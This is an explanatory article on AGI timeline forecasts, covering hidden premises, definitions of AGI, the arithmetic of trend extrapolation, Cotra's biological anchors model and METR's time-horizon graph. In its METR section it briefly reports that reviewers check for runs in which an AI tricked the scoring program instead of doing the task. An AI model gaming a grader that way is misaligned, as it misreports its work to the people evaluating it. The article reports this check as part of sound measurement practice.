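# Hidden premises in AGI timeline forecasts and disagreement over what AGI means

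## What a timeline forecast states and what it takes for granted

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Researchers, companies and forecasters have not agreed on a more precise definition, and they use different thresholds for what counts. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when such a system will arrive. Some forecasters survey experts, some extend trends in computing power or in the tasks that AI systems can complete, and some model how quickly AI could take over AI research itself. Their forecasts range from the present day to the next century.

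Two forecasts from 2026 show how much timelines vary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) put AGI at 2050. LEAP is a standing panel that includes scientists, economists and people from industry and policy. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027.

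The two dates are for different events, so the 23 years between them do not measure a disagreement. The panel's AGI is a product on the market that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all their non-physical work, at a limited cost. A Superhuman AI Researcher is, roughly, a system that a company would choose to use alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. A company could have such a system in-house well before anyone could buy the panel's AGI. Some disagreement remains, because Lifland and colleagues also see a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, and such AI is much more similar to the panel's AGI.

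### The parts of a forecast

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, recommended analysing expert disagreements about AI by listing every premise a prediction needs, including any its author used without noticing, and looking for the one the other side rejects. They tried this on the philosopher J. R. Lucas's argument that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence (roughly, a statement that a formal system can express about itself but cannot prove). The argument works only if a real program on a real machine behaves like an idealised formal system that instantly knows everything it could prove. Whether programs do behave like that is a much narrower question than whether AI is possible. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that exposing a premise usually makes a forecast less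 certain, because the forecast then applies only to futures in which that premise holds.

A forecast that gets its date from a trend needs a few standard kinds of premise. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote down nearly all of theirs in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), so their simplest model is a good example. Its target event is the Automated Coder, an AI that the leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The measured quantity is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. The rule for extending the trend is that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 (no speedup) keeps doubling at a fixed pace. The threshold premise, which links the quantity to the event, is that an uplift of 20 amounts to an Automated Coder. The forecast is conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible.

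People discussing timelines usually leave most of this unsaid. Someone who says "AGI by 2030" often leaves the listener to supply a definition of AGI. A survey answer gives an event and a year, but not what the expert extrapolated or how. Extension rules are easy to overlook because a well-established trend looks like a fact about the world. Armstrong and colleagues used the example of Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Anyone who projects it forward assumes that the pattern will continue, and perhaps also that a free market will.

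The threshold premise is often the weakest. Lifland and colleagues had earlier forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder from time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. By August they conceded that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues found a similar gap in their 2026 review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Modellers who date AGI from the computing capacity of the human brain assume that this much computing is enough for AGI, which nobody has demonstrated.

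A forecast may also need a premise linking one event to the next. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputed such a premise in the November forecast, which treats the step from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability at everything as one more research milestone. People with long timelines tend to think that this step will have to wait for things from outside AI research, such as data from other fields. If they are right, even strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research gives little reason to expect the later event sooner.

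A forecast's conditions are probably the part most easily left out of headlines. The November date is conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Sarma and colleagues largely assume that current investment and scaling will persist, and they mostly don't explore the alternative, another "AI winter" of stalled progress. Someone who expects tough regulation or a credit crunch can accept every other step of such a forecast and still not expect AGI on its date.

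### Capability, deployment, transformation

Even a carefully worded target event can leave unclear what has to have happened. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability exists once any system has it, most likely inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when the capability is part of widely used products or workflows. Transformation begins when it measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

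Computer scientists typically forecast when a capability will exist, and economists typically forecast its economic effects. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right, but only if about fifteen years pass between the capability and its effects, a premise neither has stated. A lag that long has a precedent. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. But software spreads much faster than electric motors did (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch), and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. Someone who expects a lag of two years has to conclude that either the researcher or the economist is wrong.

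The 2027 and 2050 dates also refer to different stages of availability. A Superhuman AI Researcher only has to exist inside one company, while the panel's AGI has to be on sale at a tolerable price, though it need not have changed any economy yet.

### From a trend to a date

The arithmetic that turns a trend into a date is short. Suppose a quantity now stands at *q* and doubles every *D* months. After *t* months it stands at *q* × 2^(*t*/*D*). Setting this equal to the threshold *T* and solving for *t* gives the wait:

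*t* = *D* × log₂(*T*/*q*)

The logarithm is the number of doublings that separate the present level from the threshold.

If the best AI scores 10 points on a hypothetical test, the best score doubles every 6 months, and 160 points would amount to AGI, then AGI is four doublings, or 24 months, away. If AGI instead requires 320 points, the score has to double once more, and the wait is 30 months. If the threshold stays at 160 but the score doubles every 12 months, the wait is 48 months.

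Doubling the threshold therefore adds one doubling time to the wait, while doubling the doubling time doubles the whole wait. An error in the threshold has little effect on the forecast if it is within a factor of two or so. But an error of a factor of a million amounts to about twenty doublings, or ten years in the invented example. Estimates of some thresholds, including the computing capacity of the brain, could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

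The August model of Lifland and colleagues fits the formula directly. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its makers, took present uplift to be 2, the threshold to be 20 and the doubling time to be 5 months. The quantity that doubles is uplift minus 1, so it has to grow from 1 to 19. That is about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time, within the range of figures that the three forecasters discuss, moves the date like this:

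| Input changed | Wait from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Threshold of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |

The present level affects the date most here. The figure of 4 comes from an April 2026 survey in which staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated their own speedup, and people probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The figure of 1.2 is the upper end of what METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found in a study. METR thinks its result is too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. The two figures give forecasts twenty months apart, and the choice between them depends on which bias is larger.

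The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. The date will come sooner if doublings get quicker because AI is helping with the research, and later, or possibly never, if the trend flattens out.

### Compute and effective compute

Many forecasts are about compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Developers did this by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and using better chips.

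Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same ability with less compute. If a new method needs a third of the compute, a developer with an unchanged budget can build something that would have taken three times as much compute before. Forecasters often multiply physical compute by the efficiency gain to get effective compute. If physical compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

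Estimates of algorithmic progress are imprecise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at roughly 2- to 6-fold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and he admits that his guess could change from one day to the next. Forecast dates depend heavily on which estimate is used. If physical compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a thousandfold rise in effective compute takes three years at the bottom of Ho's interval, 21 months at his best guess and 15 months at the top.

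Multiplying the two factors also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that some better methods save proportionally more at larger scales. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM with 10¹⁵ FLOP of training, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of that gain comes from two changes that help more in larger training runs, the move to transformers and a new balance between model size and the amount of training data.

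If that is right, much of what researchers measured as algorithmic progress was a by-product of growing compute. A forecaster who expects spending on compute to level off but algorithmic progress to continue at its old pace is relying on a pace that the spending helped to set. Like Ho, I am cautious about this result, because the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP and the extrapolation covers another five orders of magnitude. Ho also suspects that better training data accounts for a large share of the gains.

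### What a single year stands for

Forecasters usually have a probability distribution over many possible years, and a single year is a summary of that distribution. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. The mode is the single most likely year. Because AGI could arrive many decades from now but cannot arrive in the past, these distributions tend to have a long tail of late years, which puts the mode before the median.

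Toby Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026) describes Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode was 2028, but Kokotajlo saw only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Reporting any one of these years as "Kokotajlo's timeline" would be accurate but would omit most of his forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists several newspaper articles from around the start of 2026 that compared the group's old modal year with a newer median and presented the gap as a change of mind. Kokotajlo's forecast had in fact changed, but measuring the change requires comparing his medians, which moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

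The mean, or ordinary average, is no use here, because it is undefined or infinite if there is any chance that AGI never comes. Koby Lewis explains why in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short note on the forum LessWrong. To get a mean, one weights each possible date by its probability and adds up the results. But if a catastrophe or a lasting ban prevents AGI, for instance, that outcome has either no date or an infinitely distant one. This rules out a finite mean even if the chance of "never" is 1% and all the rest of the probability falls in the next decade. A forecaster can get a finite answer by averaging only over the futures in which AGI arrives, which gives a conditional mean. The median doesn't have this problem unless the chance of "never" reaches one half.

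The LEAP figure of 2050 is a conditional median. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year this will happen if it does. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. Someone who holds both views gives a 40% chance, half of 80%, that this happens by 2050. Their overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That point falls between 2050 and 2065, since the experts' conditional chance is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The 2027 forecast assumes instead that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so adjusting it in the same way would require a probability for that assumption.

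## The biological anchors forecast: dates from computing power

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is the best-known AGI timeline forecast based on computing power. Cotra wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, to estimate when an AI developer could first afford to train a "transformative model". Her median estimate was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

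Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), not AGI. She defined TAI as software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. AI that only complements human workers could meet that definition, so in one respect TAI is a lower bar than AGI. But she based her calculation on a model able to do almost everything a remote worker can, which is a good deal closer to AGI than her definition requires, and she used the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would need.

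### The six anchors

Nobody knew in 2020 how much computation a transformative model would take. Cotra reasoned that the human brain proves general intelligence is possible, so the computation that went into producing the brain might be a guide. Each of her "anchors" counts that computation differently and gives the FLOP needed for a transformative model with 2020 algorithms.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation involved in one person's learning. Cotra assumed the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, so the total is about 10²⁴ FLOP. She then raised this figure about a thousandfold, partly because AI systems learn from far more data than people do and partly because evolution may give babies a head start.

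The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by the brains of every animal since the first neurons. Most of those animals were tiny, so Cotra treated the nematode worm as typical. If 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and each performed 10⁴ FLOP a second, the total over 10¹⁶ seconds is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The other four anchors start from the size of the model:

*training FLOP* = *F* × *H* × *D*

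Here *F* is the amount of computation a model does per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. *D* is the number of data points it has to learn from, which grows with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). *H*, the effective horizon length, is how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. *H* may be about a second for a model learning to predict the next word, but it could be months or years for one learning to master new skills from scratch.

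Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty, and made short-, medium- and long-horizon versions of the neural-network anchor. The genome anchor also has a long horizon, but its model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
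| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, *H* up to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized calculation, genome-sized parameter count | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, *H* from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, *H* from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
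| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra chose the weights by judgment. She doubted the lifetime anchor because it implied that some company could already have trained a transformative model for perhaps $30 million to $1 billion, and none had. For the same reason, she ruled out any requirement below 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of those up to 10²⁷, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability.

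Cotra argued against the genome anchor using mice, whose genome is about as large as ours. If genome size determined the cost of training an AI to learn how to learn, training one that could pick up new video games as people do would have cost about $2 million in 2020. Researchers had tried to build such an AI and failed.

### From a requirement to a date

To get a date, Cotra needed to estimate how much compute a developer could afford in each year. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) describes the three trends she used. In her forecast, the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years until it has fallen about a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025, capped at 1% of the largest country's GDP. Algorithmic progress halves the compute required about every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.

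The forecast multiplies spending by FLOP per dollar to get a single figure for the compute a developer can afford in a given year. The compute required for a transformative model is a probability distribution, weighted across the anchors, that shifts down as algorithms improve. The chance that such a model is affordable by that year is the share of the distribution below the affordable figure. This gave about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The "none of these" share counts as no TAI this century.

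Cotra gave the medium-horizon anchor the most weight. She assumed that a transformative model would do ten times as much calculation as a brain, so *F* is 10¹⁶. Based on existing networks, a model that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and under her scaling rule it would need about 10¹³ data points. Multiplying *F* by the number of data points gives 10²⁹ FLOP for every second of horizon, though her full distributions centre on about ten times that. The middle of the medium range is roughly 30,000 seconds, or nine hours, so the median requirement is 10³⁰ × 30,000, or 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

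Training AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, so a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP. The price halves twice by 2025, when a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the $1 billion that Cotra expected a developer to spend by then buys 4 × 10²⁶. Better algorithms cut the requirement to about 5 × 10³³ FLOP over the same period, but that is still 13 million times more than $1 billion buys.

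Together, the three trends shrink the gap by a factor of 2.6 a year, which would close it in 2042. But for this anchor Cotra capped the savings from algorithms at a factor of 1,000, which they reach in 2040 at her assumed pace. Spending reaches its own cap, 1% of American GDP, about two years later. These caps push the date back to around 2044, or a little later in Cotra's own model, where the curves flatten gradually.

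The same calculation for the other medians puts the lifetime anchor in the late 2020s, the short-horizon anchor in the mid-2030s, the genome anchor in the early 2040s and the long-horizon anchor in the 2060s. The evolution anchor's median is not reached this century. For the medium-horizon anchor, cutting the requirement a hundredfold moves the date from 2044 to 2037, while holding spending at $1 billion moves it to 2065.

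### What has to be true

The method depends on the premise that training compute is what limits AI progress. Epoch AI gave two reasons to believe this. First, the compute developers used had grown about ten-billionfold since 2010, while measured algorithmic efficiency had grown only 44-fold since 2012. Second, many methods that came to dominate the field were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to run them properly.

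Later evidence has mostly supported this premise. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander credits Cotra with foreseeing that AI would keep improving smoothly as data centres grew. The main exception is test-time compute, the extra calculation a model does while working on an answer, which has driven much of the progress since 2024 but which Cotra didn't count. Alexander thinks this omission made little difference on a scale of a dozen orders of magnitude. He is probably right about the date, but test-time compute has made training FLOP a poorer measure of what a system can do.

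Another premise is that biology puts an upper limit on how much computing could be needed. Cotra put 90% on the evolution anchor or less computing being enough, though she thought 75% was defensible. She argued that AlphaStar's entire training run used less computing than evolution did in a second, which on the evolution anchor should have made it about as capable as the first tiny animals with neurons. Since it was far more capable than that, she concluded that deliberate training must be much more efficient than natural selection. The argument is good for StarCraft but weaker for abilities nobody had yet trained into a machine. The 90% estimate also depends on developers being able to get the data and training environments they need.

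The forecast also depends on the step from affordable compute to an actual system. Cotra expected her model to overstate the chance of TAI in the next few years, because data, testing or regulation could cause delays, and to understate it by the 2070s, because researchers would probably have found another way to build it. For the period in between, 10 to 50 years out, she did not know which error was larger and used the model's output unchanged. Her median falls in that period, so it relies on the two errors roughly cancelling.

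*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) shows how much this step matters. It runs Cotra's model using 2022 predictions about hardware prices, spending and algorithms from superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, but keeps her estimate of the requirement. This moves the median to about 2080, and the largest single cause is slower predicted growth in spending. Hadshar notes that some of these predictions already looked wrong by 2023.

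With those inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance that the compute for TAI is affordable by 2070. When the organisers asked superforecasters directly for the chance of TAI by 2070, the median answer was 3.8%. The question defined TAI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, and the same group gave AGI a 13% chance by the same date. Some of the gap between 35% and 3.8% therefore comes from the definition. The rest suggests that the superforecasters did not think affordable compute would be enough.

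### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) attacks the whole approach in a series of imaginary dialogues. It opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander points out that Moravec's forecast of computing power was nearly right. Moravec's error was in the threshold premise, the claim that a brain's worth of computing would be enough.

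Yudkowsky thought that Cotra's forecast had the same problem in a more elaborate form. He argued that brains and computers use calculation so differently that the amount one needs is a very poor guide to the amount the other needs, and that a machine's needs depend on how much its designers understand. He noted that her proposal would take ten trillion times as much computing as the single brain that earlier forecasters had used. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant well before 2050. Alexander compares this to the development of aircraft, which nobody could build in 1900 and many people could build in 1920, a change that a steady gain in efficiency doesn't describe.

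Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions Cotra explicitly did not make, about how TAI would be developed and how closely her compute estimates should track anyone's overall timeline. He also defended a more modest use of the method in a post on his blog Cold Takes, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argued that if brute force would probably be affordable by mid-century, then TAI will probably come by then, by that route or a cheaper one.

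Read as a rough upper bound, the report has held up so far. But an upper bound gives no reason to think that early dates are unlikely, and Cotra's model gave only about an 8% probability to the years before 2030. Yudkowsky also rejected the "soft upper bound" reading in his dialogue. Alexander thinks that the new methods Yudkowsky expected have not displaced deep learning, but that Yudkowsky still had the better answer on timing, because he had argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly or something else would replace it before the 2050s.

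### A lower bar in 2022

Cotra moved her own median for TAI from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022, giving it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The first reason on her list, which was in rough order of importance, was that she now thought automating most AI research would be enough, whereas she had been imagining AI that could automate science in general. She reasoned that systems able to automate most AI research could soon lead to automating the rest. This argument assumes that a shortage of compute for experiments would not hold them back.

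The lower bar also made the anchors that require less computing power more likely. A model that writes code for AI experiments doesn't have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person, so short-horizon training might be enough. Cotra also mentioned faster progress on some benchmarks, but much of the ten-year shift came from a new view of what transformative AI requires, even though the term stayed the same.

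### Which parameter was most wrong

In his retrospective, Alexander attributes the forecast's error to underestimating algorithmic progress. He draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra's model and a successor model with Epoch AI's measurements. Spending and hardware prices were close to the forecasts, but algorithms had become about 3 times as efficient each year, compared with the roughly 1.3 times Cotra had assumed. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year rather than the forecast 3.6-fold.

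Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained the leading classifiers of 2012 to 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the best of 2012. The compute required fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of 2 to 3.5 years, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative model that doesn't exist. She acknowledged that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

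Most of the error came from the choice of benchmark, which was matching AlexNet's performance. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy one. If the biggest gains also depend on the size of the training run, as the 2025 experiments on algorithmic progress suggest, a study that holds performance at a low, fixed level will miss most of them.

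The date is very sensitive to this parameter. For the medium-horizon anchor, with Cotra's assumptions about hardware and spending unchanged and no ceiling on algorithmic gains, it moves like this:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Basis | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | Cotra's assumption for this anchor | 2042 |
| 1.7-fold | AlexNet study, unadjusted | 2039 |
| 2-fold | Low end, International AI Safety Report | 2036 |
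| 3-fold | Epoch AI's figure in the retrospective | 2032 |
| 6-fold | High end, International AI Safety Report | 2029 |
| 10-fold | Anson Ho's best guess | 2027 |

If the thousandfold limit on algorithmic progress stays in place, all these dates return to about 2044. Faster progress would only reach the limit sooner, by 2026 at the threefold rate, and the developer would then have to wait for money and chips. Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. In Cotra's model, that requires correcting both the pace of progress and the limit, and the limit has received much less attention.

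The 2030 date that Alexander quotes for a corrected forecast comes from the model in Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, which builds on Cotra's and adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Davidson's original inputs gave a median of 2043, and Crox got 2030 by using Epoch AI's figures instead. Davidson's target was AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, which is a definition of AGI. The move from Cotra's 2052 to 2030 therefore involves a change of target as well as better data. According to Sarma and colleagues, compute-based models now generally centre on the 2030s.

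Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The lifetime and evolution anchors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart. Compute would cover that distance in 31 years at Cotra's long-run pace, ignoring ceilings, and in less than 13 at 10.7-fold a year. Starting from Alexander's figure of about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, growth of 10.7-fold a year would have passed the lifetime anchor's median around 2025 and would reach the short-horizon anchor around 2028. World economic growth has not taken off since 2025, but this is only weak evidence against the lifetime anchor because half of that anchor's probability lies above its median.

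Alexander says that current systems have ruled out the short-horizon anchor as well, since they can already do most tasks that take people seconds. That doesn't seem to follow, because Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed to judge a change during training, not the length of task the finished model can do. A model that learns from second-by-second feedback may be able to complete tasks that take hours, and the anchor fails only if about 10³¹ FLOP of such training is not enough.

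Other inputs may have been off too. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander shares a comment from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, about how much less efficient than the brain Cotra assumed AI would be. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn made the more general criticism that Cotra should have used distributions, not single values, for hardware prices and algorithmic progress. Her model included a wide range of possible computing requirements but almost no uncertainty about how fast developers would approach them. That is probably much of the reason it gave so little probability to dates that now look ordinary.

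Forecasters can get quite different dates from the same spreadsheet by changing its many inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls that soon after the report came out, he set each parameter to the value he thought right and got a median of around 2030. Some critics conclude that forecasters choose a date by intuition and then set the parameters to match. Alexander replies that Cotra had little freedom with the most important parameter, because hardly anyone had measured algorithmic progress. This is fair about the AlexNet figure, but Cotra relied on her own judgment when she assumed slower progress than that figure and set a ceiling on it.

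### How long compute can keep growing

The corrected forecasts depend on growth in training compute that could not continue for long under the original model's assumptions. If compute grows fivefold a year while the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, a developer must spend 3.8 times as much each year. At that rate, spending on a single training run would rise from $1 billion in 2025 to about $275 billion, or 1% of American GDP, in 2029. Longer training runs could delay this by perhaps a year.

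At that pace, with algorithms improving threefold a year, the medium-horizon requirement can be met around 2030, shortly after spending hits the cap. The long-horizon anchor's date depends on how fast algorithms improve after that. If they keep improving threefold a year, the date is about 2036. If progress drops back to 1.4-fold a year because much of it depended on ever larger training runs, the date is about 2043. Cotra's model treats spending and algorithmic progress as independent, so it can't represent the second case.

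The cap on spending also assumes that developers can buy whatever they can pay for. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, and a shortage of electricity, processors or memory could slow growth before the money runs out. Investors could also lose patience. Alexander guesses that a collapse in AI investment would cause a delay of only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy the failed firms' data centres cheaply and carry on. One of his readers replied that nobody would then pay for new chip factories, so total compute would grow by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed multiple. In that case, none of the dates above would hold.

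## METR's time-horizon graph: dates from a trend in ability

Forecasting AGI from computing power requires deciding how much compute is enough. Forecasters can avoid that question by extending a trend in what AI systems already do. The best-known such trend comes from METR, whose graph plots the time horizon of each leading model against the model's release date. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people posting the graph online to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR does not draw that conclusion, and deriving a date for AGI from the graph requires several premises beyond the data.

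### How METR builds the graph

Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They use self-contained tasks, such as implementing a function or training a classifier, with written instructions and results that a program can score. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. A task's "human time" is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took. If one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the human time is four hours, the square root of 2 × 8.

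An AI then attempts each task, usually six times, and each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task is scored on a scale, METR sets the pass mark at human level. For a set of eight-hour machine-learning tasks, for example, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for runs in which the AI tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task.

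The next step is to fit a logistic curve to each AI's results. If *p* is the AI's chance of success on a task with human time *t*, then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. *α* reflects how capable the AI is, and *β* how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, so the left side is zero and *t* = 2^(*α*/*β*). The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds are four to one. If every doubling of task length halves the odds, an AI with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes has odds of two to one at 30 minutes and four to one at 15, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

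A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long the AI works on them. AIs usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

Finally, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates, so that steady doubling looks like a straight line, and calculates the doubling time from the slope. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line.

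### From one hour to a work week

As of March 2025, the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. METR noted that the pace might have risen in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points for this.

METR enlarged its task suite to 228 tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for the period after 2023, down from 165 days with the old suite, and about 196 days for the whole period since 2019. Changing the tasks and using fewer models therefore shortened the estimated recent doubling time by a fifth, with no new models added.

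The estimates for single models are much less certain than the trend. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, two months later, the estimate is about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, it takes 13 months to go from the low end of that interval to the high end.

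The upper ends are so high because only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. When an AI succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the point where its curve crosses 50% lies near or beyond the edge of the data, and small choices in the analysis move it a long way. For example, Alexander Barry's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a METR research note, reports that fixing one modelling mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. By May 2026 METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

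METR responded with a new suite of much longer tasks, presented on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

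The original trend was therefore too slow. Three doublings at seven months each would have taken the horizon from one hour to eight by late November 2026, but METR now finds about 40 hours. The comparison is imperfect because, as Faisal notes, the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates rather than measurements.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The graph's vertical axis is in hours of human work. Reading it as a scale of AI ability assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out obvious exceptions. Some spatial reasoning puzzles take people seconds but defeat AI systems, and AI can quickly do other tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

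The most thorough test of this premise is *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, in which the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time *t* that humans take to do it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(*t*) with a flexible curve, *f*(log₂ *t*), which can rise steeply in some places and slowly in others but has the same shape for every AI. They also estimated each task's own difficulty from how often the AIs solved it. Their versions predicted success on held-out tasks better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures, though for most individual AIs the improvement was too small to be sure of.

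Their curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, and human time predicts difficulty well overall. But the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one. A model therefore needs only a small gain in ability to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30, but a much larger gain to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which is also a tenfold rise.

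This mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons lay in the flat stretch. For the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide, and Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend. The finding matters more for future horizons. METR's timed tasks went up to about 30 hours, and there is no particular reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate for longer tasks. The horizon could rise sharply with little change in ability if another flat stretch lies between a week and a year, or stall while models continue to improve if the curve is steep there.

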